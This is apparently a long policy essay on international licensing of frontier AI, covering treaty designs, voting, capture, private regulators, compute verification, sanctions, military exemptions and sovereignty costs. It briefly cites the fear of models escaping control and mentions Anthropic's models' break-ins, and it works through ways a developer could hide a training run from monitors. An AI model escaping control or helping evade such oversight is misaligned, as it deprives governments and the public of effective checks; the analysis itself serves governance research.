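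A large club could influence how Halden trains its models by making safe training a condition of access, but it could not forbid the training. That is a serious weakness if the main fear is that a model will escape before release. Developers would also tend to apply to the most lenient regulator if members recognised each other's licences. A joint office would prevent this, but members would have to pool more sovereignty.

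According to Trager and colleagues, a club of a few friendly states could reach agreement sooner than the whole world, and its members would trust one another with more information. But outsiders would have less reason to respect rules they had no part in writing. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and expand later, and that the prospect of such a group might persuade other states to negotiate a global regime.

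### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that combines national testing with an international duty to stop. Testing would be triggered by a compute threshold, which national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would set and revise. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would evaluate a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

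If the institutes found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the proposal treats US and Chinese membership as essential.

The proposal isn't clear about who bears the burden of proof. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden on Halden, as a licence does. But the duty to pause applies when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the evidence were inconclusive, Halden would have to pause under the first wording but could continue under the second. The evidence would probably often be inconclusive, because Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe.

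It is also unclear how international the decision would be. According to the same paper, security clearances may prevent institutes from running the most sensitive tests on foreign models, so they would have to accept one another's results. Halden's home institute would do the deepest testing and would answer to the government that wants the model approved. The paper's recommendations don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. The Trump administration's block on early access for Britain's institute shows how easily one government could weaken such a network.

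The treaty's remedy is more precise than the IAIO plan's, because it would stop one dangerous model without stopping the rest of a country's AI industry. But the member states would still have to carry out the pause, and the treaty has no trade rules as automatic as the IAIO's to punish a state that refused.

### One state, one vote?

All these arrangements need a way to make decisions, and most states have had little practice making decisions about AI. In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 states were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that only seven states were party to all of them.

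States without a frontier developer would still have a lot at stake, because a licensing body would influence which models their citizens could use and on what terms. Trager and colleagues word their import rule in two ways, which would affect these states' exports differently. In one version, every jurisdiction in a product's supply chain must hold a certificate, so a software company in an uncertified African country could lose its export markets even if it used a licensed American model. In the other, only the country where the developer trained the model needs a certificate, and the same company could keep exporting.

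To help poorer countries qualify, the IAIO would monitor companies for any government that asked, but that government would remain responsible for penalties. This would be cheaper for the country than building its own regulator, but would leave it dependent on an organisation in which it might have little influence.

If all 193 UN members joined a licensing body and each had one vote, a simple majority would be 97. The 118 states could then pass a standard by themselves, even if every country with a frontier developer opposed it. A two-thirds majority would take 129 votes, 11 more than they have. The United States and China would probably refuse to join a body whose other members could outvote them so easily.

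Weighted voting has the opposite problem. Trager and colleagues mention national income as one possible basis for the weights. Another would be investment in AI. They reproduce figures for private AI investment in 15 leading countries in 2022, which total about $87 billion, 54% of it American and 15% Chinese. Those figures are old, but if votes had been weighted by them, the United States could have passed anything by simple majority without allies. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed partners to pass a proposal but could still have blocked any proposal alone.

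A council is the usual compromise. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board judges to be most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues think a similar rule could work for AI, combined with seats for other states. Unlike permanent seats in the UN Security Council, the reserved seats would pass to different countries as the ranking changed. A council could also require two majorities, one among states with frontier developers and one among the rest. This would prevent either group from imposing standards on the other, but it would also let either group block an urgently needed standard.

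Trager and colleagues observe that consensus tends in practice to give powerful states more influence than majority voting does, though it sounds fairer because every state has to agree. It would also work badly for decisions on individual licences. Suppose a council of 15 members needs consensus to grant a licence, and each member has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a sound application. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. If the council instead needed consensus to refuse a licence, one government friendly to the developer could get a dangerous model approved.

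It would make more sense for governments to vote on the standards and for technical staff to apply them. Bayer proposes roughly this arrangement, in which states could veto the founding standards but not the technical enforcement, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours. Technical staff are better than diplomats at judging whether a test proves what Halden claims. But how much risk to accept is a political choice, and governments would be avoiding it if they gave the staff a vague standard to interpret.

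### Could someone take over the licensing body?

A licensing body that could stop the world's most valuable companies would be an obvious target for them. It would also need their help, because a few private organisations hold much of the expertise in frontier AI. *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Endowment, would let companies supply tools and advice but give them no final say over norms or enforcement. Bayer would go slightly further, letting them help regulate interfaces but not define the categories of risk alone.

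The Carnegie Council's rule seems safer, but it only deals with formal power. If the body's staff trained at the big developers and hope to return there, the companies may be able to influence its decisions without a vote. Long bans on moving back to industry would help, but they would also make it harder to hire good people.

Governments could misuse the body too. Many people in democracies would be alarmed if officials from an authoritarian state could vote on an American or European company's technology. Such officials might use an application to delay a rival or learn trade secrets. The fear about secrets has some basis, since Trager and colleagues say that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear technology. Officials might also demand political censorship as a condition of approval, since China's own rules already require models to be tested for political content.

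This is a good argument against letting a political council vote on each application under direct licensing. It is weaker against certified-state licensing, where foreign governments would never vote on Halden or see its files. They would still vote on standards, and perhaps on whether Halden's country deserved its certificate, so a hostile majority could do serious damage. A club can leave authoritarian states out, but China has its own frontier developers and would keep building models under whatever rules it chose.

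Governments elsewhere have their own reasons to worry about domination by democracies. A licensing body in which the United States held most of the votes could bar whole countries from a model and call this a safety measure. US export controls already barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Several safeguards could make such abuses less likely, and a narrow mandate is probably the most important. Bayer would confine the organisation to catastrophic risks and exclude privacy, bias and market regulation, on which governments have not yet agreed worldwide. An official who wanted to censor Halden's model would then have no legal basis for doing so. But Bayer also suggests that the organisation could later develop branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. If governments want the mandate to stay narrow, they should write it into the treaty and require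 every member to ratify any extension.

Bayer also proposes a right of appeal, rotating seats and public comment on important decisions. Appeals are routine in national licensing, but an AI tribunal would have to examine secret evidence about the model and how it could be misused. Halden could lose a year's lead to a wrongful refusal if it had to keep its model offline during an appeal. If it could release the model in the meantime, the licensing body might win too late to prevent misuse.

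Powers can also be divided so that no single body writes the rules, judges cases and punishes violations. The IAIO plan partly does this. It leaves licences and trade restrictions to states, as in civil aviation, but the IAIO would both write the standards and judge whether states met them. A separate panel could do the judging instead.

A sunset clause would end the body's powers after a fixed period, perhaps ten years, unless members renewed them. This would reassure states that fear a permanent world regulator. But any government whose consent was needed could demand concessions at renewal, and if the talks failed, every international restriction could lapse on the same day. A safer version would keep existing licence conditions in force for a year or two while governments negotiated a replacement.

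Narrow mandates, appeals and split powers all have a track record in other fields, but none has been tested by a powerful government losing a decision about its most valuable technology. Sunset clauses and Bayer's interface registry are even more speculative as ways to control an international AI regulator.

### Many bodies instead of one

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that any single organisation could do the job. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy works like this, with treaties, scientific panels, development funds and smaller groups of governments each handling part of it.

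Supporters of using several bodies instead of one give three reasons. First, AI raises several different problems, and the body that assesses the science need not be the one that sets military rules. Second, membership can vary, so that some work involves every state and some involves only a few that trust each other. Third, governments can begin without a treaty, which might take many years to negotiate and ratify.

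Klein and Patrick acknowledge that without a central authority, institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. A state that dislikes one body can also turn to another or create a rival.

They also criticise the aviation model that Trager and colleagues rely on. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and needs different standards in different fields. They add that private companies dominate AI development, whereas the aviation body's members are governments, and that near-universal treaties are badly suited to a period of rivalry between the West, China and Russia.

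The first of these points is much weaker if only frontier developers need a licence. Health regulators could still set the rules for AI in hospitals, and a licensing body would only decide whether Halden could safely build and release the underlying model. The point about rivalry is harder to answer, and events since 2024 have mostly gone the way Klein and Patrick expected. Governments have created a UN panel and a UN dialogue, companies report to the OECD, and separate groups signed pledges in Washington and Paris.

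All of these bodies could comment on Halden's model, but none could refuse it a licence. If the danger is as great as supporters of licensing believe, at least one institution in the patchwork needs that power. A regime complex can include such an institution. Trager and colleagues themselves expect that AI may need several overlapping regimes, with the IAIO handling civilian systems.

### Private regulators

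The policy analyst Dean Ball wants several private regulators instead of a central one. Under the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission would license these regulators, and developers could choose among them. Halden's chosen regulator would publish safety and security standards and audit the company every year.

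In return, Halden would get protection from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm that customers caused by misusing its model. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover Halden's own use of its models, so victims could still sue if a model escaped during internal testing.

Ball's first objection to a single government regulator is that it could be captured, and not only by AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals whose work AI threatens would have strong reasons to lobby for rules that made AI less useful. He also thinks governments adopt new technology too slowly to supervise AI well, and that legislators often fail to fund agencies they claim to support. His example is the American bureau that enforces export controls on chips, which has relied on outdated computer systems. Competing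 private regulators could try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI.

He is even more doubtful about international regulation and sees no current path to it, given the rivalry between the United States and China. He believes that each country has a right to decide how to use AI within very wide limits, and he worries that policing even those limits might require worldwide surveillance. He argues that private regulators can work across borders more easily than governments can.

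Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke the licence of any private regulator it found negligent, and all of that regulator's clients would lose their legal protection. Halden would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that also approved reckless competitors. The threat would be less credible if one regulator served most of the industry, because the commission would hesitate to expose every large developer to lawsuits at once.

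Ball's scheme is also voluntary, so Halden could decline to join and release its model anyway. The incentive to join may be weakest for catastrophes, where a licence matters most, because a developer gains nothing from protection against the part of the damages it could not pay. The incentive is much stronger for smaller and more common harms, such as fraud by customers.

A government could adopt Ball's system of competing regulators but make it mandatory. Halden would have to get approval from one of them before training, and the government would remain responsible for the regulators' decisions. Since Trager and colleagues would let states choose how to meet the international standards, a country with such a system might well qualify for an IAIO certificate. Ball would probably object that this turns his alternative to licensing into a form of licensing.

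## How would compliance be checked and breaches punished?

Whoever issues the licences, governments will want evidence that nobody trains a model above the threshold without a licence, and that licensed developers keep to their conditions. An unlicensed developer might hide its computers or use known computers for undeclared work. A licensed developer might submit one model for testing and sell another.

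*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared work. For declared work, outsiders have to confirm that the developer made its model as it claims and that the test results are genuine. For undeclared work, they have to account for the computing done at known data centres and rule out secret ones. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do all of this, but much of the technology is unbuilt or untested.

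### How easily could someone hide a training run?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times Halden's run, and tells nobody. Each chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. The developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 40 MW.

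In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. They draw on a study in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below it. The study included very few small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate rests on it alone.

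But the developer could do the illegal run inside a large data centre that its owner has already declared, rather than in a separate building. The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, and Belfield gives the example of a 960 MW Amazon campus beside a nuclear power plant. The illegal run would take up about 4% of a campus that size. A satellite would show the campus but not what its chips are doing.

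The developer could also split the run between sites or stretch it over a longer period:

| Arrangement | Chips | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Five sites, 100 days | 5,800 at each | 8 MW |
| One site, two years | 3,960 | 5.5 MW |
| 4,706 sites, about two years | 16 at each | 0.02 MW |

The second row ignores the efficiency lost by splitting. The last row comes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), where the sites exchange updates over ordinary internet connections. The hardware would cost about $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. The simulation extrapolates a long way, since the largest real run of this kind used about 200 times less compute.

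A two-year training run makes little sense today, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months at the current pace of progress. But if a treaty slowed progress across the field, cheating through a longer run would become more attractive.

Distributed training is a much bigger problem for low thresholds. Rahman estimates that a developer could pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in ControlAI's scheme, with $31 million of hardware at 34 small sites. Monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't expose the sites, because each would need less bandwidth than an average American household has. Rahman thinks tracking chips is more promising, because a distributed run needs more chips than a concentrated one.

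### Checks from outside

The least intrusive method is to have developers report their own training runs, tests and incidents. Officials can compare the reports with one another and punish false statements. Developers disclose only what they choose to, which limits the intrusion but also weakens the check. Even an honest report can omit the most important incident if the developer doesn't know about it, as Anthropic's would have done before it discovered its own models' break-ins.

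Whistleblowers make lying about compliance riskier. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In a case against Merrill Lynch that ended in a $415 million settlement, three informants received a total of $83 million. A frontier developer has many employees who might be tempted by a reward that large. A government behind a secret project could stop employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors also interview staff regularly in person.

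Chip sales records are harder to falsify because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies. Whoever ran it would see what customers bought and could infer some of their plans.

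A registry of new sales would miss chips that are already in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that around a million would remain untraced. Those chips would be enough for more than 30 runs like the one above, although they probably belong to many different owners.

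A register of data centres would record where chips are. Officials could compare it with sales records to look for discrepancies, and Belfield suggests auditing chips at random. If an operator registered a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them, an auditor who checked 100 registered chips at random would have a 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or roughly 95%, chance of finding at least one missing. Officials could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal from a server at a known location, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But a chip in its registered location could still be training an illegal model. Saboteurs could also use the register to locate strategic infrastructure.

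Satellites and power data can find unregistered sites, and satellites can do so without anyone's permission. Power data can mislead, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night, and some American ones use up to 500 MW. Owners can also hide a site, for example by building underground and pumping the heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out the existence of an actively hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents). The 29,000-chip run is within that range.

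Power readings from a known data centre are more revealing, because training has a distinctive pattern of power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a statistical test catches most long training runs within a day, even when the operator tries to disguise them. This is promising for detecting illegal training at a declared site, but somebody has to install the meter and trust its readings. A competitor could also use the readings to learn how busy the site is.

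### Checks from inside

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, check for tampering and compare the operator's logs with its declarations. They could also install devices that record the data passing between chips, or rerun part of a declared job on a trusted computer to see whether they get the same result. Without such devices, inspectors may learn little about past training from a visit. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs.

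Each of these steps brings outsiders closer to the developer's code, data and model. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides vet and that report only whether the rules were followed. They expect operators could get around the technical checks until researchers have solved a long list of problems, so early inspections would have to rely heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Belfield would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips and racks, which protects more secrets but checks less.

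The most intrusive step is to give inspectors the model itself. They can then check whether its safeguards work and whether it has abilities the developer didn't disclose, but they won't learn about a second model kept elsewhere. If they find that the model can break into banks, for example, their own governments might want to use that knowledge.

Findings will often be open to dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that small changes in how testers word their questions can greatly change a model's score. It also cites Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe, but one that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help. A regulator will need evidence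 of about that quality to stop a multibillion-dollar product.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors mostly check the declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

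In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it reports much more, including uranium mining and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but a state can decline it. Iran applied the protocol without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021.

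Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean up. AI inspectors would have no equivalent test, because after an illegal training run the developer can copy the model to a few drives, delete the logs and return the chips to lawful work. Inspectors would have to catch the run while it was happening, or rely on records that the operator couldn't alter.

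The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides for routine visits to declared plants and also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, although it may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect secrets. The convention's executive council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request.

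No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria's record casts doubt on the argument that the threat alone deters cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. They worked through special missions, and nobody invoked the challenge procedure. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site, risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and invites a demand in return.

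An AI treaty could provide for inspections that don't depend on one government accusing another. It could require an inspection whenever a site's power use or chip count differed from its declaration by more than a set amount, and add random visits. Baker and colleagues also note that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

### Britain loses access, and gets it back

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report, according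 to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The institute had no legal right to object, because developers give it access voluntarily. It had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

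The US government then changed its mind, as the Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

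Britain is a close American ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, yet a request from Washington still interrupted its work. Evaluators from a rival state could expect worse treatment. A treaty could give foreign evaluators a right of access and make their tests a condition of the licence. The American reason had some merit, however. If a model is very good at hacking, its home government will want to repair its own systems before showing the model to anyone else. The treaty could give that government a fixed head start of a few weeks.

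### Punishing a company

The authority can fine a licensed developer that breaks its conditions or suspend its licence. Maximum fines under existing laws vary widely. California's is $1 million, less than 0.03% of what Rahman's developer would spend on hardware to evade a 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

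Even a fine of 3% of turnover might not be enough to deter a breach. Suppose Halden has a turnover of $20 billion and would gain $500 million by skipping a safety condition, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught (all invented figures). The maximum fine is $600 million, but the expected fine is only $150 million. The authority would have to threaten a fine of more than $2 billion, or catch more than five in six such breaches, to make them unprofitable on average.

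Suspending a licence is a stronger threat because the developer loses more when its model is more valuable, but it doesn't work on a developer that never applied for one. To deal with such a developer, governments would need criminal law and powers to seize its chips and delete its model, and they could never be certain they had found every copy.

An authority might also be able to switch off chips remotely. Baker and colleagues want any such action to require approval from several parties, since whoever controlled the switch could use it to shut down a competitor or an enemy's economy.

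### Punishing a state

Trager and colleagues propose two trade penalties, import bans and chip controls. If a government tolerated illegal training, an import ban would hurt a state that sells AI products abroad but would do little to one that wants a powerful model for its own use. Withholding chips would affect both.

Under Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI met an international agency's standards. Belfield models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards. Five chip-producing economies would be enough to start it: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers couldn't easily prepare by stockpiling, because chips soon go out of date.

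The pressure would be very uneven. It would be strong on countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but make none. In theory the Netherlands and Taiwan could also withhold supplies from the United States, but both depend on it for their security and would be very unlikely to try.

China is the most important test of enforcement. In 2024 Belfield judged that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but reaching a fixed threshold doesn't require the best chips. According to Rahman's hardware tables, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the speed of an H100, so about 48,000 of them could do the work of the 29,000 chips in the example if they ran equally efficiently. Chinese owners already have about 1.12 million frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's estimate, and the example's 29,000 chips are less than 3% of that number.

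Cutting off supplies would not stop China from training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It could still slow China down at the frontier, where each generation of models has needed far more compute than the last, but this effect will shrink as Chinese factories improve. The threat is also weaker because the United States already restricts what China can buy. Belfield's agreement might work better as an offer to ease those restrictions if China accepts inspections, though this offer will also be worth less to China as it makes more good chips at home. Belfield's plan can therefore still discipline countries that import chips, but China would need other reasons to join.

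### Military and secret projects

Compliance is hardest to check when a state trains a model for its armed forces, because the state can guard the site, keep the electricity records secret, close its airspace and imprison whistleblowers.

Trager and colleagues exempt military and intelligence AI from their plan. They expect serious risks to appear first in the civilian sector, and they think civilian rules could test methods that governments might later apply to their armed forces. Another argument for the exemption is that the major powers would probably refuse to sign any agreement that let foreigners examine their weapons.

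Fishman's manifesto, by contrast, allows no military exemption, and the conditional AI safety treaty would ideally have none either. If the fear is that a model will escape human control, it doesn't matter whether the military or a civilian company built it. With an exemption, developers with army contracts might also ask their governments to relabel civilian projects as military ones.

Arms control treaties have handled military programs in two ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and doesn't require them to accept IAEA safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention can cover every member's armed forces because it bans the weapons outright, so its inspectors only have to confirm that they are absent. Inspectors checking a licensed military AI model would have to study the model itself, which is what the army most wants to hide.

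States could compromise by exempting military models from outside testing while still counting military chips. Suppose an army declares 50,000 chips at a sealed site and lets inspectors verify the number and meter the power from outside. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Other governments would know that the army could train at most six models a year the size of the example, but not how dangerous those models were. This is better than no limit, but it would do little to reassure a rival unless the permitted number of chips was much smaller.

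If a state declared nothing, the others would depend on their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six methods of verification, but warn that third parties find such intelligence hard to check. Smaller members would have to trust what a great power said it had found, and the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 give them good reason to hesitate.

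## What would states give up, and what would they gain?

A government that joined a licensing regime would accept that someone outside its control could stop a project it supported. In return, it would gain a say over foreign projects that it cannot influence today. States with frontier developers would make most of the concessions, and many of the people who benefited would live elsewhere.

### Why a licence costs more than a recommendation

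In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why states often choose soft law over stronger rules. They looked at how binding and precise a rule is, and how much authority states delegate to others to interpret and apply it. An increase in any of these usually raises the sovereignty cost. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, quotes their account of these costs, which range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues" to the loss of authority over a whole field and then to deeper intrusions on the state.

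Security rules for AI laboratories show how a state can give up sovereignty in stages. The OECD Principles recommend that AI systems be secure, and a government can ignore them. If a treaty made the same recommendation binding, the government would have to act but could decide for itself what counted as secure. If the treaty specified protection against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, the government would have less room to argue, though it would still judge its own developers. It would give up the most if an outside body did the judging, because that body could overrule it even when it sincerely believed that its developer, the hypothetical Halden, had met the standard.

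Abbott and Snidal saw delegation as the main source of unanticipated sovereignty costs. Negotiators can read a precise rule before they sign it, but they can't foresee the decisions officials will make under it ten years later, which in the case of AI would concern systems that don't exist yet.

Hathaway, a law professor at Yale when she wrote the article, finds this definition of sovereignty costs too broad. Taken literally, it means that anything that changed an outcome would reduce a state's sovereignty. She prefers to count only reductions in a state's autonomy, and thinks an agreement that delegates nothing to an international body probably has little or no sovereignty cost. By that measure, a treaty in which states only promised not to train models above a threshold would have almost none, though a government that badly wanted such a model would disagree. Still, her narrower definition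 identifies the part of a licence that would reduce sovereignty most, which is that an outside body makes the decision.

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, separates four things that people call sovereignty:

- International legal sovereignty is a state's standing among other states, which lets it sign treaties.
- Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside authority over decisions at home.
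- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border.
- Domestic sovereignty is a government's ability to control what happens inside the country.

A state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. A government today may be free of any outside authority over AI and still have little control over a foreign model that its citizens reach through the internet, or over a secretive laboratory in its own capital. If it joined a licensing treaty, it would use its legal standing to give up some of that freedom, and might gain better control at the border and at home. A recommendation would leave all four kinds of sovereignty roughly as they are, so the government's control would remain weak.

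Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, in which states give tasks to international staff, from pooling, in which states decide collectively and may have to give up their vetoes. The pooled sovereignty that a licence requires can involve both. For instance, member governments might set the standard by majority vote and let international staff decide each application.

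Suppose instead that every government kept a veto over decisions about its own companies. If the licensing body refused Halden a license, Halden's government would overrule it, so the refusal would only be advice. Governments do make joint decisions while keeping their legal vetoes. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) call this "soft pooling", and find it in informal groups like the G7, whose decisions bind members politically but not legally. Soft pooling can produce a code of conduct for companies willing to sign it, but it can't stop a developer backed by its own government.

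### The powers at stake

Bradley and Kelley (2008) identify eight types of authority that states can grant to an international body. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has one, the authority to do research and give advice. A licensing regime would need several more, such as the authority to regulate, monitor and settle disputes. The table shows which national powers this would affect. The "Today" column describes the usual position, and the other columns describe proposals. Where a proposal leaves something unspecified, the table uses the natural reading.

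| Power | Today | Direct licensing | Certified-state licensing | Market-access club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | National legislature | International body | International body sets a minimum, and states can add to it | Member governments together |
| Deciding on a national company | National government, if its law allows | International body | National regulator | A member's regulator or a joint office for sales in the club; the home state for everything else |
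| Admitting inspectors | National government | International body | National regulator for developers; the international body inspects the regulator | The developer, as the price of access |
| Keeping defence projects secret | National government | National government if the treaty exempts the military; otherwise shared | National government | National government |
| Setting industrial policy | National government | National government, but it can't promise its developers a licence | National government, but it must join in trade restrictions | National government, but developers that ignore the rules lose a market |
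| Hearing appeals | National courts | International tribunal | National courts | Courts of the member that refused, or a joint tribunal |
| Leaving | No regime to leave | National government, after a notice period | National government, but it loses its certificate and some trade | Members may leave and lose automatic access |

Under certified-state licensing, much of the sovereignty states would give up is control over industrial policy, because the trade rules could force a government to stop buying from an ally.

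A market-access club takes no legal power from a state outside it, so that state's Westphalian sovereignty remains intact. But if the club's market is large enough, the state's developers will follow the club's rules anyway, and its government will lose some practical control over its own industry without having had a vote on those rules.

The right to withdraw limits what a state gives up, because no loss has to be permanent, but it also limits what the other members gain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. A big AI training run takes about that long, so under the same clause a state could announce its departure, start the run and be close to finishing when its obligations ended. Two years' notice would protect the other members much better, but a government that had changed its mind would be bound for longer.

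### The United States

Most frontier developers are American, so most license refusals would affect American companies. The US government would also give up more real power than any other government, because it can already regulate those companies at home and control who gets their models abroad.

The constitutional obstacles are serious. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. Congress can also approve an international agreement through ordinary legislation, as it has for trade deals. That requires only a majority in each house, but opponents in the Senate can usually demand 60 votes to end debate.

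Even with the votes, a court might object under the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much power Congress can hand over. In 2006 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not law that American courts could enforce. Treating them as law would have raised "serious constitutional questions in light of the nondelegation doctrine", a passage Zaring quotes in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*. A licensing body would make the same kind of later decision whenever it revised a threshold or a test.

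Zaring also quotes the legal scholar Julian Ku, who notes that international bodies are largely independent of the usual federal controls. Congress can cut an American agency's budget, and the president can usually replace its leaders. Neither could act alone to do the same to an international licensing office. But the problem may be manageable. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how American scholars have compared the growth of international institutions with the rise of federal agencies during the New Deal. Courts struck down parts of the New Deal on nondelegation grounds in 1935, but have since let Congress give federal agencies very broad powers.

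Certified-state licensing would avoid most of these difficulties. Congress would create an American regulator, and each new international standard would take effect in the United States only when Congress or the regulator adopted it. If they adopted it late, the country could lose its certificate, but no foreign official would be giving orders to an American company. The disadvantage is delay, which matters when a standard responds to a newly discovered danger.

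The United States would gain mostly influence over other countries' projects. It can restrict chip exports, but it can't stop a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous model on chips the laboratory already has. A verified regime would also let American developers slow down without losing their lead to a rival. Both gains are worth more if the American lead is short. But the United States has the most influence over the terms while its lead is long, when it has the least reason to negotiate.

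### China

China's formal obstacles are lower. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and no opposition party or independent court is likely to block ratification. China's regulator already decides whether public AI services can launch, so the government is used to licensing developers, but not to having anyone else license them.

States would probably give up the most by accepting inspections and appeals. China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, so an inspector who visited a civilian laboratory might also learn about military work. As for appeals, China refused in 2016 to accept an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. It might still comply with an AI tribunal it had helped to design, but other states would want to know what would happen if it didn't.

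Licensing could also interfere with China's industrial policy. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which has won them users around the world. Under the stricter licensing proposals, an authority could refuse to let them publish the weights of their most capable models.

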